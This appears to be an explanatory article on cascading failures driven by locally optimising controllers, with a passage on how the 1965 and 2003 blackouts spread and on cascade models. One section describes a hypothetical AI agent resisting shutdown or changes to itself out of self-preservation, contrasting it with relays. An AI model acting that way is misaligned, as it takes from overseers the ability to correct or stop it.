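# How local objectives in automatic controllers cause cascading infrastructure failures

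## What local controllers do and how one failure causes another

An automatic controller is a device or program that measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, and acts without waiting for a person. Power grids, stock exchanges, telephone networks and data centres depend on very large numbers of them because conditions there change faster than people can react. Many of these controllers have a local objective, which is a goal that covers only the controller's own equipment, cost or task and doesn't account for the rest of the system. A relay's goal is to protect one transmission line, a trading program's is to limit one firm's losses, and a web server program's is to get one request answered. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure causes further failures or makes them more likely. It can spread through controllers that are all working as designed.

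### The control loop

The standard example of a controller is a thermostat. It measures a room's temperature, subtracts it from the set point to get the error, and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the first chapter of a control-engineering textbook, treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the field's central concept. If $r$ is the target and $y$ the measurement, the simplest controller applies a correction $u = K(r - y)$, where $K$ sets how strongly it responds. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction reduces the error.

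That formula depends entirely on $y$. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, sensing gives only a partial impression of the surroundings, and ideally the goal determines what to sense. A thermostat in the hall has no reading from the bedroom or from the gas network that a million other thermostats draw on during the same cold evening. It doesn't need either reading to control the temperature of the hall.

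A feedback correction in the right direction can still destabilise a loop if sensing, computation or actuation adds enough delay, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world. For example, a controller might apply a correction once a minute equal to the whole measured deviation. A deviation of 10 disappears in one step if the measurement is current, but if the measurement is a minute old, the deviation cycles through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 indefinitely. With the same delay, a stronger correction makes the swings grow.

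A controller's goal can take the form of an objective, which is something to improve, or of a constraint, which is something never to violate. A heating system might have the objective of burning as little fuel as possible and the constraint of never letting the pipes freeze. Objectives allow trades, such as a little more fuel for a little more comfort. Constraints rule some options out whatever they would save. (Designers sometimes replace a constraint with a penalty in the objective, and then a large enough saving can buy a violation.) In the usual notation, controller $i$ chooses its action $x_i$ to

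$$\text{minimise } f_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to } g_i(x_i) \le 0,$$

where $f_i$ is its own cost and $g_i$ its own limit. A system-wide constraint has the form $G(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) \le 0$. It depends on what all the controllers do together, and nothing in controller $i$'s problem mentions it.

### How a power grid stays in balance

*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report on the August 2003 blackout in both countries, describes two physical facts that make a grid hard to run. First, electricity travels at close to the speed of light and is expensive to store in bulk, so supply must equal demand at every moment. (Large batteries have since eased the storage problem, but a battery must match its output to demand just as a power station does.) Second, operators cannot direct alternating current along a chosen path without equipment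 too expensive for general use. The current divides among all the paths open to it in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly the opposition each path offers to the flow.

A grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand balance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes each grid as a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step, normally at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). The machine slows down when demand exceeds supply and speeds up when supply exceeds demand. Most generators have a governor, a controller that raises output when frequency is low and lowers it slightly when frequency is high.

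A governor in Florida measures only the speed of its own shaft, yet in steady conditions that speed reflects the balance of supply and demand across the entire grid east of the Rockies (Texas and Quebec run separate ones). This local measurement is unusually helpful because it carries information about the whole system. If frequency falls too far despite the governors' response, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to keep the rest of the system from collapsing.

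Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but builds the electric and magnetic fields that motors and transformers need. Consuming reactive power lowers the local voltage, and injecting it raises the voltage, so most generators have a second controller, an automatic voltage regulator, which adjusts their reactive output. But under heavy load reactive power travels only short distances. The Task Force notes that lines also consume a great deal of it when heavily loaded, though they are net producers when lightly loaded. A city can therefore run short of reactive power while distant generators have plenty to spare, and its voltage can collapse while frequency is still close to normal.

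Protective relays are the controllers that matter most for cascades. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a switch, called a circuit breaker, to open when the measurement passes a set limit. This disconnects, or "trips", the line or generator. There are good physical reasons for the limits. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards the vegetation below. A large deviation in frequency causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades. A short circuit, which engineers call a fault, sends a very high current through a line and lowers its voltage. A relay can isolate that line in less than a tenth of a second, before the disturbance harms anything else.

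A grid under severe strain shows high currents and low voltages, as it does during a fault. The Task Force found that commonly used relays cannot tell the two conditions apart, so they disconnect healthy lines and widen the blackout. Operators try to avoid such strain by leaving enough spare capacity to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component.

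### Four ways a failure spreads

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google engineers' 2016 book on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Positive feedback is the reverse of the thermostat's loop because the response to a deviation enlarges it. Both kinds of loop can exist in one system, because every controller can reduce the deviation in its own measurement while their combined actions enlarge the deviation in the whole system.

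**Load shifts to neighbours.** When a line trips, its power moves at once to the remaining paths. In computer services, a program called a load balancer shifts the load in a similar way. In Google's example, a cluster of servers handling 1,000 requests per second starts receiving 1,200 when another cluster fails. Its servers run out of memory or processor time and some crash, so the cluster completes well below 1,000 requests per second rather than dropping only the extra 200. The load balancer may then send the traffic to other clusters and overload them too, possibly within a couple of minutes.

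**Equipment disconnects to protect itself.** Suppose a large power station fails and the grid's frequency drops. When the frequency reaches the lower limit set in another generator's relay, the relay disconnects that generator to protect its turbine. This removes more supply, so the frequency drops further and reaches the next generator's limit. This can happen without any overloaded lines. Because the whole grid shares one frequency, generators hundreds of kilometres apart can disconnect almost simultaneously if their relays have the same setting.

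**A shared service is lost.** Components with no direct connection to each other can all depend on a third. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. An operator puts a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of it. The cache handles 90% of requests, so the service can now take 3,000 per second with only 300 reaching the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which can answer only a tenth of them. Every program that relies on the database then stops getting answers, even though the database itself had no fault.

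**Reactions add load.** A program that gets no answer usually tries again. This is sensible for one program, but thousands retrying together can overwhelm a server. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later on top of the usual 10,100. The server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300 the second after, and so on until it may crash and pass its load to others. Cutting new requests to 9,000 per second may not fix the problem, because rejecting requests also takes work and retries alone can keep the server overloaded. Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports for overloads that outlasted their trigger, and found that retries sustained more than half of those they identified. Because they looked only for this kind of overload, the figure doesn't show how often retries contribute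 to outages in general.

Real cascades mix these routes. A shifted load puts a second line out of service only when a relay disconnects the line or the line physically fails. How far a cascade goes depends on the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, known as the branching ratio in mathematical models.

### Three lines with a limit of 100

The simplest useful example combines load shifting with self-protection. A town gets all its electricity through three parallel lines, which share the load equally because they are identical. Each line can carry 100 units and has a relay that disconnects it if its load goes above that. Lightning then knocks out one line.

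| Load per line before | Town's demand | Load per line after losing one | What the relays do | Supply left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | 90 | Nothing | 180 |
| 70 | 210 | 105 | Disconnect both remaining lines | 0 |

At 70, the relays save every line but cut off all supply. Even if one relay is slightly quicker than the other, the last line would then carry 210 and trip as well.

With $n$ lines carrying $x$ each and a limit of $L$, losing one leaves $nx/(n-1)$ on each of the others, so the system survives only if

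$$x \le \frac{n-1}{n}\,L.$$

For three lines this gives a threshold of 66.7. The threshold depends on the number of lines in service, $n$, which no relay in the example measures. Before the lightning strikes, each relay reads 70, which is below its limit of 100 but above the threshold. After one loss, $n$ is 2 and the threshold falls to 50, so even the system that survived at 60 would not survive a second loss unless somebody reduced the load first.

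The loss is out of proportion to the problem. Two lines can carry 200 units and the town's demand is 210, so disconnecting customers who use 10 units, just under 5% of demand, would have kept the other 200 supplied. That requires a controller that can measure the total and reduce the town's demand. A relay measures only one current and can open only one switch. Opening the switch cuts the current to zero, which meets the relay's objective of "no more than 100".

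The example is harsher than a real grid in some respects. Real lines commonly have a higher emergency rating as well as a normal one, and a line 5% over its limit takes time to heat up, during which an operator may be able to relieve it by changing the output of generators. The example also simplifies how load is shared, since parallel lines rarely share it equally. Raising the relay limit to 110 would save the town at 70 per line, but not above 73.3. If the lines really cannot carry more than 100 for long, one of them may sag into a tree and fail anyway, perhaps with damage. The town could instead keep spare capacity, but that costs money. Huang and colleagues observe that operators of computer services choose to run them in a vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient. The town has a similar incentive, since it gets 30 more units out of the same equipment at 70 per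 line than at 60.

### Self-protection and self-preservation

The relays in this example show self-protection, in which equipment disconnects or shuts down under a preset rule to avoid damage or interruption to itself. This differs from self-preservation, in which an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to choose its own steps towards a goal) acts to keep itself running or unchanged because this helps it reach its goal. For example, an agent tasked with keeping a warehouse cold cannot do so after someone switches it off. If it can account for that in its planning, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

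A relay protects equipment by switching it off, whereas a self-preserving AI agent would try to stay on. If a circuit breaker jams, the relay's signal has no effect, and any backup that then operates is one that an engineer installed beforehand. An agent pursuing a goal might look for another way to reach it. A technician can also change a relay's setting without resistance from the relay, while a self-preserving agent would, by definition, resist such changes. A blackout in which thousands of relays open is therefore evidence about preset rules, but it is not evidence either way about whether AI agents would resist a shutdown.

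Relays and AI agents both use a control loop. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) draws on an argument by the control theorists Antsaklis and Rahnama that every autonomous system is a control system because it has goals and a mechanism for achieving them. By that broad definition, an AI agent that decides when a battery charges is a controller, and it can have a local objective just as a relay can.

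The claim is that autonomous controllers with local objectives could turn cascades like these into a catastrophe. The controllers would not need a drive for self-preservation, since three relays with one fixed rule are enough to black out the town. But that blackout is not a catastrophe, because the relays disconnected the lines before they were damaged, and operators can reconnect them once they have reduced demand below what the lines can carry. For the claim to hold, the failure would have to spread to other infrastructure, destroy equipment, or last long enough to kill many people. Its proponents would also have to show that autonomous controllers make such an outcome more likely than the relays, governors and retry programs already in service do.

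## Blackouts caused by equipment protecting itself, 1965 to 2003

A blackout on 9 November 1965 closely resembled the example of the town with three lines. That evening, five transmission lines near Niagara Falls tripped in less than three seconds. About twelve minutes later, most of New York State and southern New England, and much of Ontario, had no electricity. The outage affected an estimated 30 million people, some for more than half a day. Four weeks later, the Federal Power Commission (1965), then the US electricity regulator, told the President that a relay had started the blackout. The relay had operated at its setting, with no short circuit or broken equipment before the trip. Investigators took six days to find it.

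### The relay at Niagara

The five lines ran north from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant to the Toronto area. The first to trip, line Q29BD, had a backup relay that operated at about 375 megawatts (MW), although the line could safely carry considerably more. In 1956 a circuit breaker at Beck had failed to open during a fault, and the plant lost all its generation. The plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, later reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 modified the relays to detect faults beyond the next switching point on the line. Detecting those faults required the lower, more sensitive setting, which seemed harmless because the lines carried much less than 375 MW at the time.

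By November 1965 the five lines were carrying more power, because winter was approaching and breakdowns at a steam plant had forced Ontario to import more from the United States. The average flow on one of them, Q29BD, had reached 356 MW. The system's operators did not know that the relay's limit was 375 MW. At 5:16:11 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation took the flow to that limit, and the relay opened the line. Its load moved to the other four lines, which tripped 0.9, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.7 seconds after the first.

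The formula for parallel lines fits this case surprisingly well. If five lines share their load equally and each has a limit of 375 MW, they can survive the loss of one only while each carries no more than 300 MW, or 1,500 MW in total. The Commission put the power flowing towards Toronto at approximately 1,500 MW. (The real lines did not share it equally, so this is only a rough check.)

With the northern route gone, those 1,500 MW reversed and went south and east through New York State. The generators at Niagara sped up when they lost their load and fell out of step with the rest of the grid, which caused violent swings of power on the lines between them. Relays opened these lines as well. Within four seconds of the first trip the region had split into four islands, which are parts of a grid that have lost their connections to one another. Their fates differed:

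- **Around Niagara** there was too much generation, so frequency rose and steam plants shut down to protect their turbines. Ten Beck generators followed within about a minute and a half, after their control mechanisms used up their hydraulic oil trying to follow the swings. The island now had too little generation, and its frequency fell.
- **New York City, New England and part of upstate New York** were short by about 1,100 MW. They had 1,650 MW in reserve, mostly in steam plants that could not raise their output quickly enough.
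- **Ontario** was badly short of generation. It split into three parts and lost about 3,800 MW of load.
- **Around Massena**, on the St Lawrence River, the lights stayed on. Engineers there had planned for the loss of the lines, and five of the local station's 16 generators tripped automatically so that the others could go on supplying nearby factories.

New York City's collapse took longest. Its utility, Consolidated Edison, had about 1,100 MW in reserve, but 350 MW of that was in one unit, Ravenswood No. 3, which added only 110 MW. As frequency fell, the electric pumps serving the boilers slowed, which reduced the plants' output further. At about 5:23 p.m., Long Island's utility cut its connection to the city to save itself. It had been sending power to the city, so the cut deepened the city's shortage, and Long Island still lost power. The city's steam plants shut down one after another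 to avoid permanent damage.

The size of the first disturbance doesn't explain how far a blackout spreads. In January 1964 the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a plant producing 1,250 MW, but its frequency dipped by only 0.05 hertz because neighbouring systems immediately made up most of the loss through strong connections. In January 1965 a loose connection in a relay circuit in South Dakota removed 240 MW and blacked out most of Iowa and parts of five other states. The Commission concluded that utilities in the north-east had connected their grids without planning or operating them as one system.

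### N-1 and automatic load shedding

The Commission had no specific responsibility for reliability, and the industry's response was voluntary. Utilities formed regional reliability councils and, in 1968, the national council that became NERC. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the national council relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest for compliance.

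The N-1 criterion became the central rule of this system. It requires that after the loss of any one component, everything still in service stays within its emergency ratings and stability limits. Operators then have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to normal limits and prepare for the next loss. Some areas apply a stricter N-2 rule, for example where a single lightning strike could take out two lines on the same towers.

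Beck's five lines would have failed an N-1 test that included the relay settings, but could have passed one that used only the lines' physical capacity. The Commission therefore recommended frequent checks of relay settings, and warned that a setting one company chose without coordinating with the others could be disastrous for them.

It also raised the possibility of automatic load shedding. Consolidated Edison's operator had full authority to disconnect customers, but no instruction specified the frequency at which to do so. In an automatic scheme, relays at substations disconnect customers in stages as frequency falls to preset levels. A simple scheme disconnects 10% of the original demand at each of three frequencies: 59.3, 59.0 and 58.7 hertz.

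Suppose an island has 10,000 MW of demand and 8,500 MW of generation, all of it running at full output. At first its frequency changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{D-S}{C},$$

where $f_0$ is 60 hertz, $D$ is demand, $S$ is supply and $C$ is the rated capacity of the running generators. $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could provide full output. If $H$ is 4 seconds, frequency falls by 1.3 hertz per second and reaches the first stage in about half a second. Demand drops to 9,000 MW and the fall slows to about 0.4 hertz per second. The second stage reduces demand to 8,000 MW, which is less than supply, so frequency recovers and the third stage never operates. The governors then remove the surplus.

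Like governors, these relays can act on frequency alone, without communicating. But generators need lower trip limits than the load-shedding relays. If a relay trips a large generator at 59.1 hertz, the generator disconnects before the second stage of load shedding can act, and the customers already disconnected may have lost their supply without any benefit to the grid. The scheme also works poorly if the deficit develops so fast that frequency falls past every stage's threshold before the switches open.

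### How a distance relay mistakes load for a fault

Relays on long transmission lines usually measure distance. During a short circuit, the impedance between the relay and the fault is roughly that of the wire between them, and it grows with the length of the wire. The relay divides voltage by current to get this impedance:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}.$$

If a line has 0.4 ohms per kilometre and the ratio is 20 ohms, the fault is about 50 kilometres away.

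Engineers typically divide a relay's reach into zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line and trips it without deliberate delay. Zone 2 extends a little past the far end and waits a fraction of a second. Zone 3 covers the lines beyond the next substation and waits a second or more, so it acts only if the relays nearer the fault have failed. A relay with a longer reach will trip at a higher impedance.

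Under normal load, the ratio of voltage to current is usually high. On a 345-kilovolt line, the voltage between each wire and earth is about 200,000 volts, so a current of 1,000 amperes gives a ratio of 200 ohms. If other lines fail, the current might double to 2,000 amperes while the voltage sags to 170,000 volts, which lowers the ratio to 85 ohms.

Whether that trips the relay depends on the angle between voltage and current as well. A fault on a transmission line shifts the current by something like 85 degrees, and heavy load by perhaps 30. One common type of relay has a circular zone, which makes its reach at load angle $\theta$ equal to

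$$Z(\theta) = Z_{\max}\cos(\phi - \theta),$$

where $Z_{\max}$ is the full reach at the line's own angle $\phi$. A zone 3 reach of 150 ohms shrinks to 86 ohms at 30 degrees. The strained line, at 85 ohms, is just inside, and after the delay the relay disconnects it. With the same current and normal voltage the ratio would be 100 ohms, and the line would stay in service. So a shortage of reactive power can trip a line that the current alone would not.

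### Hidden failures and the western blackouts of 1996

The Beck relay worked as its engineers had set it, but other relays have hidden defects. *Hidden failures in electric power systems* (Phadke, 2004) defines hidden failures as random failures that cause no discernible change in the state of the network and so remain undetected. A typical case is a relay that trips only when two contacts are closed, one for high current and one for a fault in the forward direction. If the direction contact sticks closed, nothing happens for months. Then a fault behind the relay closes the current contact, and the relay trips a healthy line.

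Phadke and his colleague James Thorp described the general pattern in *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996). A nearby fault, an overload or a reversal of power exposes a hidden defect in a relay, and the false trip makes the original problem worse. They cited a study of disturbances reported to NERC from 1984 to 1988, which found that protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the major ones. Relays operate in nearly any large disturbance, often correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that faulty relays caused three-quarters of the major disturbances.

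Hidden failures undermine the N-1 criterion because they turn one loss into two, and they are exposed when the grid has the least spare capacity. The western United States had three examples in the summer of 1996. On 2 July a line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming flashed over to a tree, and a faulty relay then tripped a healthy parallel line. Much the same happened the next day, but operators in Idaho limited the damage by disconnecting customers. On 10 August, after several lines in Oregon had failed, generators at McNary Dam tripped while they were supplying badly needed reactive power. The western grid broke into islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Bae and Thorp, in *An Importance Sampling Application*, identified false trips in all three events, which were among the five most recent major disturbances on the western grid when they wrote.

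Phadke and Thorp proposed ranking relays by how much harm a false trip would do, and adding digital equipment to supervise the most dangerous ones. The supervisor could block a trip that conditions on the wider grid did not justify. But every extra condition for tripping a line adds a way for the relay to miss a real fault, when delay can destroy equipment. Protection engineers have traditionally preferred a false trip to a missed one, which is reasonable on a grid with plenty of spare lines but risky on a strained one.

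### 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began with several failures in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarised the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power. Early in the afternoon the region lost Eastlake Unit 5, a generator on Lake Erie that had been producing a lot of reactive power. FirstEnergy's computer problems began at 14:14, when its alarm software stopped working. The operators did not realise that problems could now occur without triggering an alarm.

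Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines then sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed adequately, though none was loaded above its emergency rating. Contact with a tree is a real short circuit, so the relays correctly disconnected the lines. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines, including the weaker 138-kilovolt network, which started to fail as well. The operators did not know what they had lost, so the 30-minute limit for restoring N-1 security was of little use. A line touching a tree also set off the blackout that covered Italy the following month.

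The fast phase began at 16:05:57, when a relay tripped the line from the Sammis power station to a substation called Star. The line had no fault, but its current was very high and its voltage low, and the ratio of voltage to current fell inside zone 3 of a distance relay. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force mapped many more trips by zone 3 relays, and by zone 2 relays with settings so long that they behaved like zone 3. After an hour of line failures that operators could in principle have contained, the grid broke up in about five minutes.

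| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:05–15:57 | Three 345-kilovolt lines fail in northern Ohio |
| 15:39–16:08 | The 138-kilovolt network there collapses |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips |
| 16:08:59–16:09:07 | More 345-kilovolt lines trip in Ohio |
| 16:10:36–16:10:39 | Lines trip across Michigan, and Ohio separates from Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:39–16:10:46 | Cleveland and Toledo become islands |
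| 16:10:45 | The north-east separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:10:46–16:12 | The north-east itself breaks into islands |

Generators tripped throughout the fast phase. Some shut down because frequency or voltage had left the range their equipment could tolerate, and others because their control systems could not ride out the swings. Automatic load shedding disconnected large numbers of customers in New York and Ontario, but generators continued to trip, which undid much of the benefit. More than 500 generating units at roughly 260 power stations shut down. The blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of load in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

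### What self-protection saves

Generators that stay connected for longer could be damaged, and the 1965 blackout gives some idea of how badly. Consolidated Edison's plants shut down without electricity for their auxiliary equipment. At Ravenswood No. 3, the oil pump stopped while the machine was still turning, and the main bearing burned out. Damage of this kind put 1,500 MW of the company's generation out of action. Every district of New York City had power again by 7 a.m. the next day, but the city was still relying on its neighbours to avoid a shortage when the Federal Power Commission reported on 6 December.

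A smaller utility, New York State Electric and Gas, tried to keep generating through the disturbance, but minor damage to motors at several of its stations delayed its recovery. Damage to large transformers would be more serious, because manufacturers usually build them to order and a replacement can take more than a year. If several hundred units had stayed connected in 2003 until they broke, a blackout of a few days could have become a shortage lasting months. The risk of such a catastrophe is a strong argument for self-protection.

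However, this argument applies only to trips that prevent damage, such as disconnecting a turbine running at a dangerous speed. The Beck relay disconnected a line that was well within its capacity, and the Sammis–Star relay responded to a distant fault that didn't exist. Neither line was in immediate danger, although Sammis–Star was heavily loaded and might have failed later for another reason. Raising the limits on such relays or lengthening their delays gives operators and load-shedding schemes more time to act, with little risk to the equipment. But it also weakens the backup for when a relay or breaker closer to a real fault fails, which is the problem Ontario Hydro had tried to fix in 1963.

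### The rules on relay loadability

The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and NERC's standards became binding under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) addresses the Sammis–Star problem by requiring owners to set relays so that they do not limit how much load a line can carry but still protect against all faults. Under the first of 13 criteria that owners can choose from, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, with voltage at 85% of normal and a load angle of 30 degrees. If the line in the earlier example is rated at 1,500 amperes, the test current is 2,250 amperes and the test voltage 170,000 volts, so the relay may reach no more than 76 ohms at that angle.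 It reached 86. Its owner would have to shorten the full reach from 150 ohms to about 132, and the strained line at 85 ohms would then stay connected.

FERC approved this standard in March 2010. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* recounts that the commission also directed NERC to do further work. One concern was the power swings that follow a disturbance. During a swing, the ratio of voltage to current can pass briefly through a relay's zone even though the generators are about to settle back into step. If the relay trips then, it can break up a grid that would have recovered.

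Generators have a comparable rule. When a generator raises its reactive output to support a sagging voltage, a protective relay can trip the machine because of the extra current, while the region still needs its support. TRC Companies' *NERC's Generator Relay Loadability Standard is now in effect* describes PRC-025-2, a revised standard from July 2018 that sets criteria for these relays so that generators can deliver reactive power within their capability while the system recovers.

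These standards correct settings, but a correctly set relay can still have a stuck contact. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) concluded that hidden failures still noticeably affected reliability and could disable several neighbouring components at once. The standards also apply to each relay separately, but the load a relay will face depends on what every other relay has just done. In the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, overload relays with narrow margins again helped a single line failure to spread.

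## Mathematical models of cascades, 1996 to 2012

Investigators can trace a blackout to one relay or one untrimmed tree, but they can't infer from this how often to expect another large one. In the years after the western blackouts of 1996, several groups of physicists and engineers studied blackouts statistically instead. They measured how common blackouts of each size were, and built simple models of overload to see whether the models produced the same pattern.

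### How often large blackouts happen

The main data set is a list of major North American blackouts that NERC compiled from incident reports. Reportable events included any uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes and any loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) counted 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, an average of one every 12.8 days.

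If components failed independently of one another, very large blackouts would almost never happen. Their sizes would have an exponential tail at most, which makes a blackout 20 times the average size about 22,000 times less likely than one 10 times the average. A bell curve falls faster still. The real frequencies fall much more slowly. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, found that the probability of a blackout of size $s$, measured by the energy customers did not receive, roughly follows a power law,

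$$P(s) \propto s^{-a},$$

with $a$ between 1 and 2. If $a$ is 1.5, doubling the size divides the probability by only 2.8, however large the blackout already is. (The pattern must stop somewhere, because a blackout cannot be larger than the grid.)

Large blackouts can therefore cost more in total than smaller ones, even though they are rarer. When $a$ is 1.5, blackouts of 2,000 to 4,000 megawatt-hours are about 0.7 times as common as those of 1,000 to 2,000, but twice as large. If cost is proportional to size, the larger group costs about 1.4 times as much in total, and blackouts of 4,000 to 8,000 megawatt-hours cost still more. With an exponential tail, the largest blackouts would add almost nothing to the total cost.

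When Carreras and colleagues removed the 212 blackouts that NERC's list attributes to weather, about half the total, the distribution hardly changed, which suggests that storms don't explain it.

The exact law is less certain than the frequency of large blackouts, because fifteen years of data contain few very large events and those few strongly influence the fitted exponent. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) lists reports of similar power laws in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, but it also found that a power law did not describe all of the European grid's own failure data.

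### The CASCADE model

A model called CASCADE shows how overloads alone can produce a distribution like this. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, start with $n$ identical components, each with a random load. Loads are scaled so that they lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a component fails when its load exceeds 1. The model then works as follows:

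1. A first disturbance adds a load $d$ to every component.
2. Every component with a load above 1 fails.
3. Each failure adds a fixed load $p$ to every survivor.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more components fail.

For example, suppose five components have loads of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.40 and 0.20, and $d$ and $p$ are both 0.1. The disturbance raises every load by 0.1, which takes the first component to 1.05, so it fails. That failure raises the second from 0.95 to 1.05, and the second failure raises the third from 0.92 to 1.02. The third failure leaves the other two at 0.80 and 0.60, so the cascade stops. If the second component had started at 0.78 instead of 0.85, only the first would have failed.

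The "load" need not be electrical. It can stand for anything that brings a component closer to failing, such as falling voltage.

As long as $d + np$ is no more than 1, the probability that exactly $r$ components fail is

$$P(r) = \binom{n}{r}\, d\,(d + rp)^{r-1}(1 - d - rp)^{n-r}.$$

In the five-component example, with loads drawn at random, the chance that nothing fails is 59%, and the chance that all five fail is 1.3%. Without the added load $p$, each component would fail with probability 0.1 and all five would fail together once in 100,000 trials, so the interaction makes total failure about 1,300 times more likely.

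Dobson and colleagues also analyzed a system of 1,000 components. Before scaling, the heaviest load is at the limit of 1, and the disturbance and the load added per failure are both 0.0004. They increased the average load by raising the lightest loads, which packs the components closer to the limit. The same addition then overloads more of them, so the scaled $p$ increases.

| Average load | Range of loads | $np$ | Chance that nothing fails | Larger cascades |
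|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 61% | Roughly exponential tail |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 37% | Power law with $a$ of about 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 14% | 80% chance that all 1,000 fail |

The average number of failures starts to increase sharply at a load of 0.8, called the critical loading. At a load of 0.9, a cascade either stops early or causes everything to fail.

### The branching ratio

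The product $np$ is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. To see why, suppose that during a cascade the survivors' loads lie evenly between some value $u$ and the limit of 1. About $n(1-u)$ components are then still in service. The next failure adds $p$ to each, which pushes a fraction $p/(1-u)$ of them over the limit. The expected number of new failures is

$$n(1-u) \times \frac{p}{1-u} = np.$$

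As the cascade continues, fewer components are left to fail, but each is closer to its limit, and the two effects cancel. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) uses this to approximate CASCADE with a branching process, a standard model of population growth over generations. Each failure independently causes a random number of others, with an average of $\lambda = np$, called the branching ratio. The approximation works when $n$ is large and $p$ is small.

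One initial failure causes $\lambda$ more on average, those cause $\lambda^2$, and so on. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the average total is

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

| Branching ratio | Average total failures | Chance the first failure causes no others | Size at which the power law gives way to an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | About 5 |
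| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | About 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | About 20,000 |

Raising the ratio by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large. But the chance that a failure causes no others falls only from 41% to 37%, so operators who see mostly harmless single failures could easily miss the change. The last column uses an approximation in which the probability of $r$ failures is proportional to $r^{-1.5}e^{-r/r_0}$, with $r_0 = 1/(\lambda - 1 - \ln\lambda)$. At a ratio of exactly 1, the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law with an exponent of −1.5, in the middle of the range that Dobson and colleagues found for real blackouts. Above 1, the formula for the average no longer applies. A cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs out of components.

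A component's own load is not enough to determine the branching ratio. In the 1,000-component example, the system with a ratio of 0.5 and the one with a ratio of 2 both include loads of 0.85.

The N-1 criterion doesn't limit the ratio either, because it concerns the first failure and not how failures spread afterwards. Dobson and colleagues suggested adding a separate limit that would keep $\lambda$ safely below 1. The drawback is that a lower ratio means sending less power through the same lines every day to avoid a rare event.

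CASCADE is much simpler than a real grid because it adds the same load to every surviving component, however distant. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), which extends CASCADE, acknowledges that such models also leave out the time between failures and the layout of the network. Timing matters because operators can act only during a slow phase, such as the first hour of the 2003 blackout. Later versions relaxed the assumption that a failure affects every survivor equally. In *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004), a failure adds load to only a random sample of components. *An Interaction-Dependent Model for Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Ghasemi, de Meer and Kantz) instead uses a map of which failures affect which others to pass the load to particular components.

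### Why a grid might stay near its critical loading

More detailed models have a critical loading too. In *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events*, Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002) looked for a critical loading in three models, two of which simulated outages on transmission networks. But a critical loading would explain the blackout data only if real grids operated close to it, and no utility aims to do that.

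The OPA model, named after its developers' institutions (Oak Ridge, PSERC and Alaska), offers a reason. It combines cascades that last less than a day with changes to the grid over many years. On each simulated day:

1. Demand grows by a small fixed percentage. (Real demand was growing by about 2% a year when Dobson and colleagues wrote.)
2. Some lines fail at random.
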